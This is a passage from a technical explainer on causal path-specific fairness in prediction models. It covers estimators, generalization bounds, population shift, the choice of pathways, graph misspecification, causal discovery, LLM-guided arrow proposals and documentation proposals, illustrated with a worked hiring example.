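For the cross-entropy loss, the firm has to search for the multiplier λ that makes the estimated effect zero. Ordinary IPW can't guide this search because it uses only recorded outcomes, so its estimate is the same for every λ. Nabi and Benkeser propose the other three estimators. However, when the augmented estimator's weights are correct, its estimate barely changes with λ unless the firm replaces the recorded outcomes in the formula with the predictions it is testing.

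### Simulations with wrong models

Nabi and Benkeser tested their predictions about the estimators on artificial data with two background variables, two mediators M and L, and a continuous outcome. They jointly constrained the direct effect and the effect through L, which together came to about 0.96. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 records, and measured the true effect and error of every predictor on a separate set of a million records.

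The deliberately misspecified outcome model omits the product of the two background variables. That product raises both the outcome and the chance of belonging to group 1, so the model's estimated effect of A includes some of the product's influence and should exceed 0.96. Subtracting 0.96 should then leave a positive effect.

| Wrong model | Control of the constraint in large samples | Prediction error |
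|---|---|---|
| None | All four estimators succeeded | Approached the best possible |
| Outcome | Plug-in and alternative IPW succeeded; ordinary IPW failed; augmented seemed to leave a positive effect | Never reached the best possible |
| A | Plug-in did reasonably well; ordinary IPW did poorly | Much worse with ordinary IPW |
| M | Only ordinary IPW did poorly | Near the best possible |

The outcome row agrees with the derivation, although Nabi and Benkeser call the augmented estimator's results "more equivocal" than those for ordinary IPW. Even with every model correct, ordinary IPW gave less accurate predictors in small samples and a constraint that varied more across data sets.

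The results in the row for A are better than the theory guarantees. A wrong model of A makes the gradient wrong, and the proof that the constraint holds requires a correct gradient. A wrong model of M cannot affect the corrections for people in group 0, because their mediator ratio is 1 by definition. This partly explains the row for M. Nabi and Benkeser expect worse results when the errors are more serious or group 0 is small.

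Nabi and Benkeser then tried 100 background variables, only five of which mattered. They fitted all the auxiliary models with the lasso, a regression method that shrinks most coefficients to zero. The lasso can find the right model here but converges to it slowly as the sample grows, and the augmented estimator's robustness should help most in small samples under these conditions. The plug-in and alternative IPW estimators gave lower error and better control of the constraint than the augmented estimator, which Nabi and Benkeser had expected to do best. The alternative IPW estimator did slightly better than the plug-in at every sample size. Tests with 10 and 50 variables gave similar results.

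This is fairly good evidence against choosing the augmented estimator by default for this method. But the simulations used only binary mediators and a mild kind of error, and the proof requires the gradient to have an upper limit. The gradient has no upper limit in the earlier hiring example, where experience followed a normal distribution, because the weight keeps growing as men's experience decreases.

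### Fair labels and fair predictions

Some methods try to avoid these difficulties by removing discrimination from the training data and then fitting an ordinary model. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, show that fair training data do not guarantee a fair model. They study yes-or-no decisions, count the whole effect of A as discriminatory, and assume that nothing in the data causes A. The effect is then the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions.

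A classifier can create a gap between men and women that is absent from the labels, as an invented example shows. Suppose every man has a 60% chance of a good rating, while half the women have an 80% chance and the other half 40%. Both groups have 60% good ratings, so the labels show no gap. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier predicts a good rating whenever the chance is above 50%. It therefore predicts good ratings for every man and half the women, a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that output the chances themselves would have no gap, because its average output would be 60% for both groups.

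Methods that also change the attributes face a problem raised by Nabi and Shpitser, because new applicants come from the uncleaned population. In the hiring example, men score one point lower on the test on average. If the firm adds that point to men's scores in the training data, new male applicants still arrive with their actual scores, and the gap returns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that data-cleaning methods can offer a guarantee only if they change only the labels. The firm could also adjust new applicants' scores, as Chiappa's method does, but the adjustment becomes part of the predictor and has to be correct for new applicants too.

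### People outside the training data

A constraint that holds in the training sample can fail for other people from the same population. For a fixed rule, Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap in a sample lies within t of the gap in the population with probability of at least

$$1-4\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n_1 n_0}{n}\,t^2\Big),$$

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups and n is their total. With 5,000 people in each group, the two gaps differ by at most 4.2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

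The bound above assumes a fixed rule, but training searches for a classifier that seems fair in this particular sample. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is to find one that seems fair by luck. For a finite set of H candidates, the 4 in the bound becomes 4H². With 1,000 candidates, the margin in the example grows from 4.2 to 8.5 points. These margins are guarantees, and the typical error will be smaller. A firm can get the narrower margin back by testing the finished classifier on people whose data it did not use for training.

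*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for a simpler constraint. It adjusts a predictor after training so that the groups' predictions match in specified respects. The expected violation shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of unlabelled records, however bad the original predictor was. These records contain no outcomes and are often cheap to collect.

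The result does not carry over directly to path-specific effects. Whether two groups' predictions match depends only on the predictions and group membership, whereas a path-specific effect also depends on what people's mediators would have been under a different value of A. More records reduce the random error in the estimated effect, but they don't correct the error from a wrong model of the mediators or of A. Unlabelled records can still help, since estimating the effect on a prediction doesn't require recorded outcomes.

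A model can also satisfy a constraint on its predictions but violate it on true outcomes. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) examines programs that use predicted outcomes to make decisions about people, with a demographic parity constraint on the predicted values. On real income data, about a third of the original disparity remained in true outcomes, although it appeared to be gone by every measure available at decision time. The violation comes from prediction error and does not disappear in larger populations. That constraint limits gaps between groups rather than effects along causal pathways, but a firm that limits an effect on predicted performance faces a similar risk if it claims fairness in actual performance.

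### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that new applicants come from the same population as the training data. In the worked example for the closed-form predictor, an average effect reappeared when the background variables shifted. A shift in a mediator can have the same result.

In the licence example, after the firm subtracts 1.20, being a man lowers the prediction by 0.35 for someone without a licence and raises it by 1.40 for someone with one. These effects average to zero across women because 80% of them have no licence. If a training scheme raises women's licence rate from 20% to 40%, the direct effect becomes 0.6 × (−0.35) + 0.4 × 1.40 = 0.35 points, even though the predictor has not changed. A predictor that leaves sex out would still have no direct effect.

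The firm could detect this change before it learns how any of the new applicants perform, by switching the entry for sex in their records and averaging again. A change in how managers rate people is harder to detect because the firm needs new ratings to measure it. The effect of sex on the existing predictor's output stays the same, but the effect of sex on ratings changes, and causal predictive parity requires the two effects to match.

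An effect estimated at one organisation may have the wrong sign for another. Zhang, Jung and colleagues compared the Boston hospital with a database of intensive care units across the United States. The direct effect of race was towards longer ventilation for Black patients in the national data, but for white patients in Boston. If the Boston hospital fitted a model to its own records but subtracted the national estimate, the unfair effect would grow.

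## How much depends on which pathways are constrained

Constraining one more pathway can produce a very different model, even when a firm estimates every effect correctly and meets its constraint exactly. In the hiring example, the unconstrained predictor rates men 3 points above women on average. The direct effect contributes 1 point, the two pathways that begin with experience contribute 3 and 2, and the pathway through the test alone contributes −3.

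The firm can remove a set of pathways and keep the others at their recorded size by subtracting the set's combined effect from every man's prediction, as Chiappa's correction does. The table lists only the eight sets that keep the two experience pathways together, because the graph alone does not identify the effects of the other sets. The last column assumes that half the applicants are men, that the omitted factors follow a normal distribution, and that the firm hires the half of applicants with the highest predictions.

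| Pathways removed | Change to each man's prediction | Gap left | Squared error | Men among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 71% |
| Direct | −1 | 2 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Both through experience | −5 | −2 | 7.25 | 36% |
| A → L → Y | +3 | 6 | 3.25 | 87% |
| Direct and both through experience | −6 | −3 | 10.00 | 29% |
| Direct and A → L → Y | +2 | 5 | 2.00 | 82% |
| Both through experience and A → L → Y | −2 | 1 | 2.00 | 57% |
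| All | −3 | 0 | 3.25 | 50% |

(The squared errors are calculated on the assumption that the firm then shifts every prediction by the same amount to make the average correct.) The data, the graph, the estimates and the ranking of applicants within each sex are the same in every row, yet the share of men among those hired ranges from 29% to 87%.

The remaining gap is the total effect minus the effect removed. If all four effects had the same sign, removing any of them would bring the gap closer to zero. Here the test lowers men's predicted ratings relative to women's, so removing its effect widens the gap. The direct and experience pathways together contribute 6 points, twice the total effect, so removing them reverses the gap. Removing them also raises the squared error to almost 10.5, the error from predicting the same rating for everyone.

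The method can work correctly and still widen the gap. If the test has nothing to do with the job, it was unfairly lowering men's scores. But people who expect a fairness constraint to help women may be surprised, and a firm that wants a particular result can look for a set of pathways that produces it.

### Who decides which pathways are unfair

It is sometimes easy to judge whether a pathway is fair. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) accept a pathway from sex through physical strength to hiring at a construction company. Nabi and Shpitser noted that a similar pathway would be discriminatory for an accounting job.

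Pathways through prior convictions and marital status are harder to judge as fair or unfair. With the COMPAS data, Nabi and Shpitser and Edström and colleagues accepted the pathway from race through prior convictions, while Plečko and Bareinboim imagined a court that prohibited it. Nabi and Shpitser objected to the pathways from sex through marital status to income. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* removes only the direct effect of sex in its salary example, where the mediators include marital and family status, so any effect of sex on pay through marriage stays in the predicted salaries. The team chose this because it reduced accuracy only slightly, but that has no bearing on whether marriage should affect pay.

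These researchers all leave such questions to public judgement and the law. Courts sometimes consider the kind of evidence that constrained training produces. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* mentions rulings of the European Court of Justice in which a large enough loss of accuracy helped to justify a practice. But courts usually rule on practices that already exist, and someone has to draw up the list of pathways before training starts.

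*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) requires the institution that uses the model to publish its causal graph and mark each pathway as allowed or disallowed. Kareem and Çeliktaş tried the first step for a credit model. Two experts independently proposed the direct causes of the outcome and labelled each arrow as admissible or not. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are admissible. Kareem and Çeliktaş settled the differences by consulting supervisory guidance and a text on causal fairness. With two experts and a handful of variables, the gap between the scores may be due to chance. Two credit experts also probably agree more than a bank and the applicants it rejects would.

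### Allowed mediators that carry discrimination

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Humility* that the same variable, such as education, occupation or neighbourhood, can be a legitimate mediator in one causal account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another.

In the hiring example, the effect of experience could be partly fair and partly unfair. Suppose that 1.5 of men's 2 additional years exist because earlier employers refused to hire women. Then 3.75 of the 5 points that men gain through experience come from that discrimination. Removing these points and the direct effect would leave a gap of −1.75, but the firm would need to know which women lost which jobs because of their sex, and résumés don't contain that information. Realistically, the firm can only allow the whole effect of experience, which leaves a gap of 2, or remove all of it, which leaves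 a gap of −3.

A mediator can also stand in for the sensitive attribute. If the firm records membership of a club that all men and no women belong to, and lists membership as an allowed mediator, the predictor can give the extra point for membership instead of for sex. Sex then has no direct effect on the predictions, but every prediction is the same as before. Real proxies are weaker, as experience and test scores were when the firm left sex out of its inputs.

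Plečko and Bareinboim's rule that an allowed effect must match the recorded one would forbid this if managers do not care about the club. But if every man belongs, the firm can't tell from its records whether managers reward membership or being male, so someone has to notice that membership is a proxy for sex and take it off the allowed list.

### A reversed arrow and a missing one

People who agree about which pathways are unfair can still constrain different effects if they draw the graph differently. Suppose the firm reverses the arrow between experience and the test, because it believes that people with high scores find work more easily. Fitting the reversed graph to the same applicants gives

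$$L = -A + V_L, \qquad M = 2.5A + 0.5L + V_M,$$

where V_L and V_M are the new omitted factors. The equation for ratings does not change.

| Pathway | True graph (M → L) | Reversed graph (L → M) |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 1 | 1 |
| A → M → Y | 3 | 3.75 |
| A → L → Y | −3 | −1 |
| Through both mediators | 2 | −0.75 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

The firm objects to A → Y and A → L → Y. Their combined effect is −2 in the true graph and 0 in the reversed one. A firm that used the reversed graph would conclude that its unconstrained predictor is already fair and leave men with the two-point disadvantage.

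If the omitted factors follow a normal distribution, both graphs fit the data equally well. Each graph connects every variable to every other, so neither implies an independence that the data could contradict. Knowing when things happened would help us choose between the graphs. If applicants take the test when they apply, their scores can't have caused the experience they already had.

Suppose the firm has the first arrow right but leaves out the arrow from sex to the test. It then sees only the direct unfair effect, so it takes a point off every man's prediction. This moves the true unfair effect from −2 to −3. The firm could have caught this mistake in its data, where men score three points below women with the same experience.

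Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the effect of a missing arrow in the causal graph, using synthetic loan applications with direct discrimination built in. Their "causal harm rate" is the share of applicants whose decision would change if sex changed along the disallowed pathways only. With the correct graph, the rate was 43.0%. Without the arrow from sex to the outcome, it was 1.2%, below their 5% limit, so a discriminatory model passed. Adding an incorrect arrow barely changed the rate, which was 44.5%.

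*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside fairness research, in dividing credit for a prediction among causal paths. Removing or reversing arrows in the causal graph did substantial harm, while adding false ones did little. The paper's explanation is that a false arrow carries no signal, so its weight in the fitted model is near zero.

This is a reason to include doubtful arrows, though a false arrow can prevent the graph from identifying the effect along a single pathway. If experience did not affect the test, the graph would identify the effect along A → M → Y. Drawing a false arrow from experience to the test makes experience a recanting witness, and the firm then has to treat the two experience pathways as one unless it makes further assumptions.

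### Graphs learned from data

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Nobody can consider them all by hand, so researchers use causal discovery algorithms to search for graphs that fit the dependences in the data. These algorithms often can't tell which way an arrow points, so they return a partly directed graph that represents all the graphs that fit equally well.

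In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) examined how the choice of graph affects estimates for 299 heart failure patients, with sex as the sensitive attribute and death as the outcome. They drew a benchmark graph with the help of one medical expert and the literature, and compared it with the graphs produced by four algorithms. The benchmark has 27 connections, and the comparison ignores their direction.

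| Algorithm | Benchmark connections found | Other connections added |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 3 |

Effects were estimated only for the benchmark and the FCI graph. The direct effect of sex was −6.9% under the benchmark and +3.2% under the FCI graph, and the indirect effect was −4.5% and +5.0%, respectively. These reversals are weak evidence because the standard deviations under the benchmark were above 39%. Even with the correct graph, there might have been too few patients to determine the sign of either effect.

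The change in the variables' roles is more informative. In the FCI graph, only ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) was still a mediator. Every other covariate moved from the indirect to the spurious part. A hospital that trained a model to limit the indirect effect would therefore constrain only the influence of ejection fraction under the FCI graph, but that of many variables under the other graph. Nagesh and colleagues did not train such a model, and they warn that their benchmark depends on one expert and contains cycles, which standard causal graphs do not allow.

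### Asking a language model for the arrows

Language models can add general knowledge that a data set lacks, such as that education doesn't change a person's sex. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2025) query a model about one pair of variables at a time. Their program picks the next pair by a score that combines the statistical dependence between the two variables, the model's confidence and the number of earlier queries about the pair. It adds an arrow to the causal graph if the model answers yes and the arrow doesn't create a cycle.

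To test this against a known answer, the researchers generated data from a causal graph they designed, using the 15 variables of the Adult census data. In this graph, sex and race directly affect income, but age does not. Another 25 pathways lead indirectly from these attributes to income. The researchers also added noise, mislabelled 5% of the categorical entries and included a hidden cause.

| Method | Arrows proposed (true number 28) | Share of these that were right | Share of true arrows found | Direct arrows into income |
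|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 35% | 42% | missed both |
| GES | 44 | 37% | 58% | missed both |
| Language model, every pair | 69 | 33% | 81% | found both, added a false one from age |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 79% | 46% | found both, added none |

Two other statistical methods, NOTEARS and DAGMA, found no correct pathway from a sensitive attribute to income. A firm using any of the four statistical methods to constrain direct effects would have found none to constrain. GES did come fairly close to the true total effect, because its graph contained hundreds of pathways, most of them spurious. A graph can therefore give roughly the right total effect and still be useless for choosing which pathways to constrain.

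The language model's success is less convincing than it looks. Zanna and Sano based their true graph partly on earlier fairness papers, including Nabi and Shpitser's, which the model may have seen in training. They also tuned their method's settings and reported the configurations that best matched the true graph, which a real user doesn't have. Even so, the method missed more than half the arrows. They also warn that a language model may draw arrows based on social stereotypes, which would be especially harmful in an audit for discrimination.

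### Training with a partly known graph

Another approach trains a fair model even when the direction of some edges in the causal graph remains unknown. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) sort variables by whether the sensitive attribute affects them in all, some or none of the graphs that fit the data. The strict version of their method predicts only from variables in the last group, while a relaxed version also uses those affected in some of the graphs.

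They tested both on random graphs. The table shows the results for ten variables. Unfairness here is the average change in a prediction when the sensitive attribute changes.

| Inputs to the predictor | Unfairness | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| Everything except the sensitive attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Variables that are certainly or possibly unaffected | 0.023 | 1.031 |
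| Variables that are truly unaffected | 0 | 1.065 |
| Variables that are certainly unaffected | 0 | 1.137 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from requiring counterfactual fairness, and not knowing the full causal graph adds only a little to the loss. But Zuo and colleagues derived the partly directed graphs in this test from the true graphs, so the test leaves out the mistakes that discovery algorithms make.

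If nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, a partly directed graph provably shows which variables the attribute affects, even if the directions of some other arrows are unknown. This is a natural assumption for sex. In data on 395 students, four variables depended on sex under this assumption: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. Leaving out sex and these four variables removed the unfairness and raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51.

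The method treats every pathway as unfair, so it could use neither experience nor the test in the hiring example. Zuo and colleagues made room for allowed mediators in 2024. Their penalty compares the predictions when A changes while the allowed mediators X_ad stay fixed at a chosen value x:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(\hat y_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\big|P(\hat Y\mid do(a),do(X_{ad}{=}x))-P(\hat Y\mid do(a'),do(X_{ad}{=}x))\big| .$$

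Here "do" means setting a variable by intervention. The data determine this difference if no undirected connection links the sensitive attribute or an allowed mediator to any other variable. If such connections exist, the program lists their possible directions and averages the unfairness over them.

This covers controlled effects but not path-specific ones. Zuo and colleagues state that identifying nested counterfactuals on partly directed graphs is still an open problem.

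### Satisfying several graphs or several critics

In the hiring example, holding experience fixed leaves exactly the two pathways that the firm objects to, so the 2024 penalty would fit its needs. If the firm doesn't know the direction of the arrow between experience and the test, the unfair effect could be −2 or 0. Suppose it considers adding c points to every man's prediction. The unfair effect is then c − 2 under the true graph and c under the reversed one, and the average size of the two is

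$$\tfrac12\big(|c-2|+|c|\big)=1 \quad\text{for every } c \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 2 .$$

The average penalty is the same throughout this range, so the firm chooses the most accurate model, which means changing nothing. If the graph with the unfair effect is correct, that whole effect remains. Minimising the worst case instead gives c = 1, which leaves an effect of one point whichever graph is right.

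*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) takes the worst-case approach with a graph that connects clusters of variables, which is easier to estimate than one that connects single variables. The program finds the sets of clusters that might be needed to adjust for confounding, and trains the model to reduce the largest unfairness that any of these sets implies. In Chikahara's experiments, this balanced fairness and accuracy better than existing methods. But clusters are less suitable for separating pathways. If experience and the test fell into the same cluster, the firm could not accept the pathway through one and reject the pathway through the other.

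The firm can also require a zero effect under both graphs. For a linear predictor with coefficients b_A and b_L for sex and the test, this means

$$b_A-3b_L=0 \quad\text{and}\quad b_A-b_L=0 ,$$

so both coefficients must be zero. The best remaining predictor is 2M plus a constant. Its squared error is 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the best linear predictor that is fair under the true graph alone, and it gives men a four-point advantage.

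The same predictor would satisfy both a critic who objects only to the direct effect and one who also objects to the test. Satisfying a third critic, who rejects experience as well, would leave the firm with no inputs if it uses only linear predictors. Constraining several sets of pathways at once therefore works only when the disagreement is narrow. Otherwise, the firm still has to choose which critics to satisfy.

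### Reporting and documenting the choice

An auditor can report results for many causal graphs instead of picking one. Valério and colleagues resample the data repeatedly, run a discovery algorithm on each sample under user-supplied restrictions, and collect all the resulting graphs. For each graph, they calculate how often a classifier's decisions change with the sensitive attribute, and they report the average and range across graphs.

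In a test on synthetic data with a two-valued attribute A and two other variables, X₁ and X₂, the variance of a logistic regression's scores across graphs averaged 0.0126 with no restrictions. Stating that A comes before the other variables reduced it to 0.0006. Forbidding an arrow from A to X₁ reduced it further, to 0.0001, and also lowered the measured discrimination. This low variance is not evidence that the arrow is absent, because forbidding the arrow excludes every graph that contains it. The variance therefore doesn't account for the possibility that the user was wrong to forbid it.

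The firm could report the effect of choosing different pathways in the same way, as in the table of eight sets. The number of possible sets doubles with each added pathway, so ten separate mediators and a direct effect would give more than 2,000. A practical report would have to cover only the few sets that people defend.

Zanna and colleagues propose a "Causal Card" that records the graph behind a fairness claim, the main assumptions and omissions, whether the result holds under other graphs, and what the institution will do in response. They show why it is needed using the Adult data, where three causal discovery procedures disagree about whether certain pathways are present, absent or unresolved. They want institutions to accept "unresolved" as a valid finding and to match the strength of their actions to the strength of the evidence. They also distinguish doubt about the graph from disagreement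 about which pathways are legitimate. Better data can reduce the doubt without settling the disagreement.

The hiring firm might state on a card that it constrains the direct and test pathways, that it assumes experience comes before the test, and that the estimated effect would be 0 instead of −2 if the order were reversed. A court or an applicant could then dispute each choice separately.

Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that an institution such as a bank publish its graph before it uses the model, and that a signed record tie every decision to that version. A bank accused of discrimination could then no longer redraw the graph to make its decisions look fair. But it could publish a convenient graph from the start, and their own experiment with a missing arrow shows that this would work well. An auditor with access to the model could catch this omission by switching the entry for sex. Omissions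 earlier in the graph, such as an effect of sex on a mediator, are harder to find.

Neither group has tried its proposal in a working institution, but outsiders can check the published work for mistakes. In one of Kareem and Çeliktaş's tests, the lender discriminates by penalising applicants over 55, and the reported harm rate for sex is 38.6%. That rate should have been close to zero, because sex has no effect on age in their published equations, so no pathway from sex runs through age.
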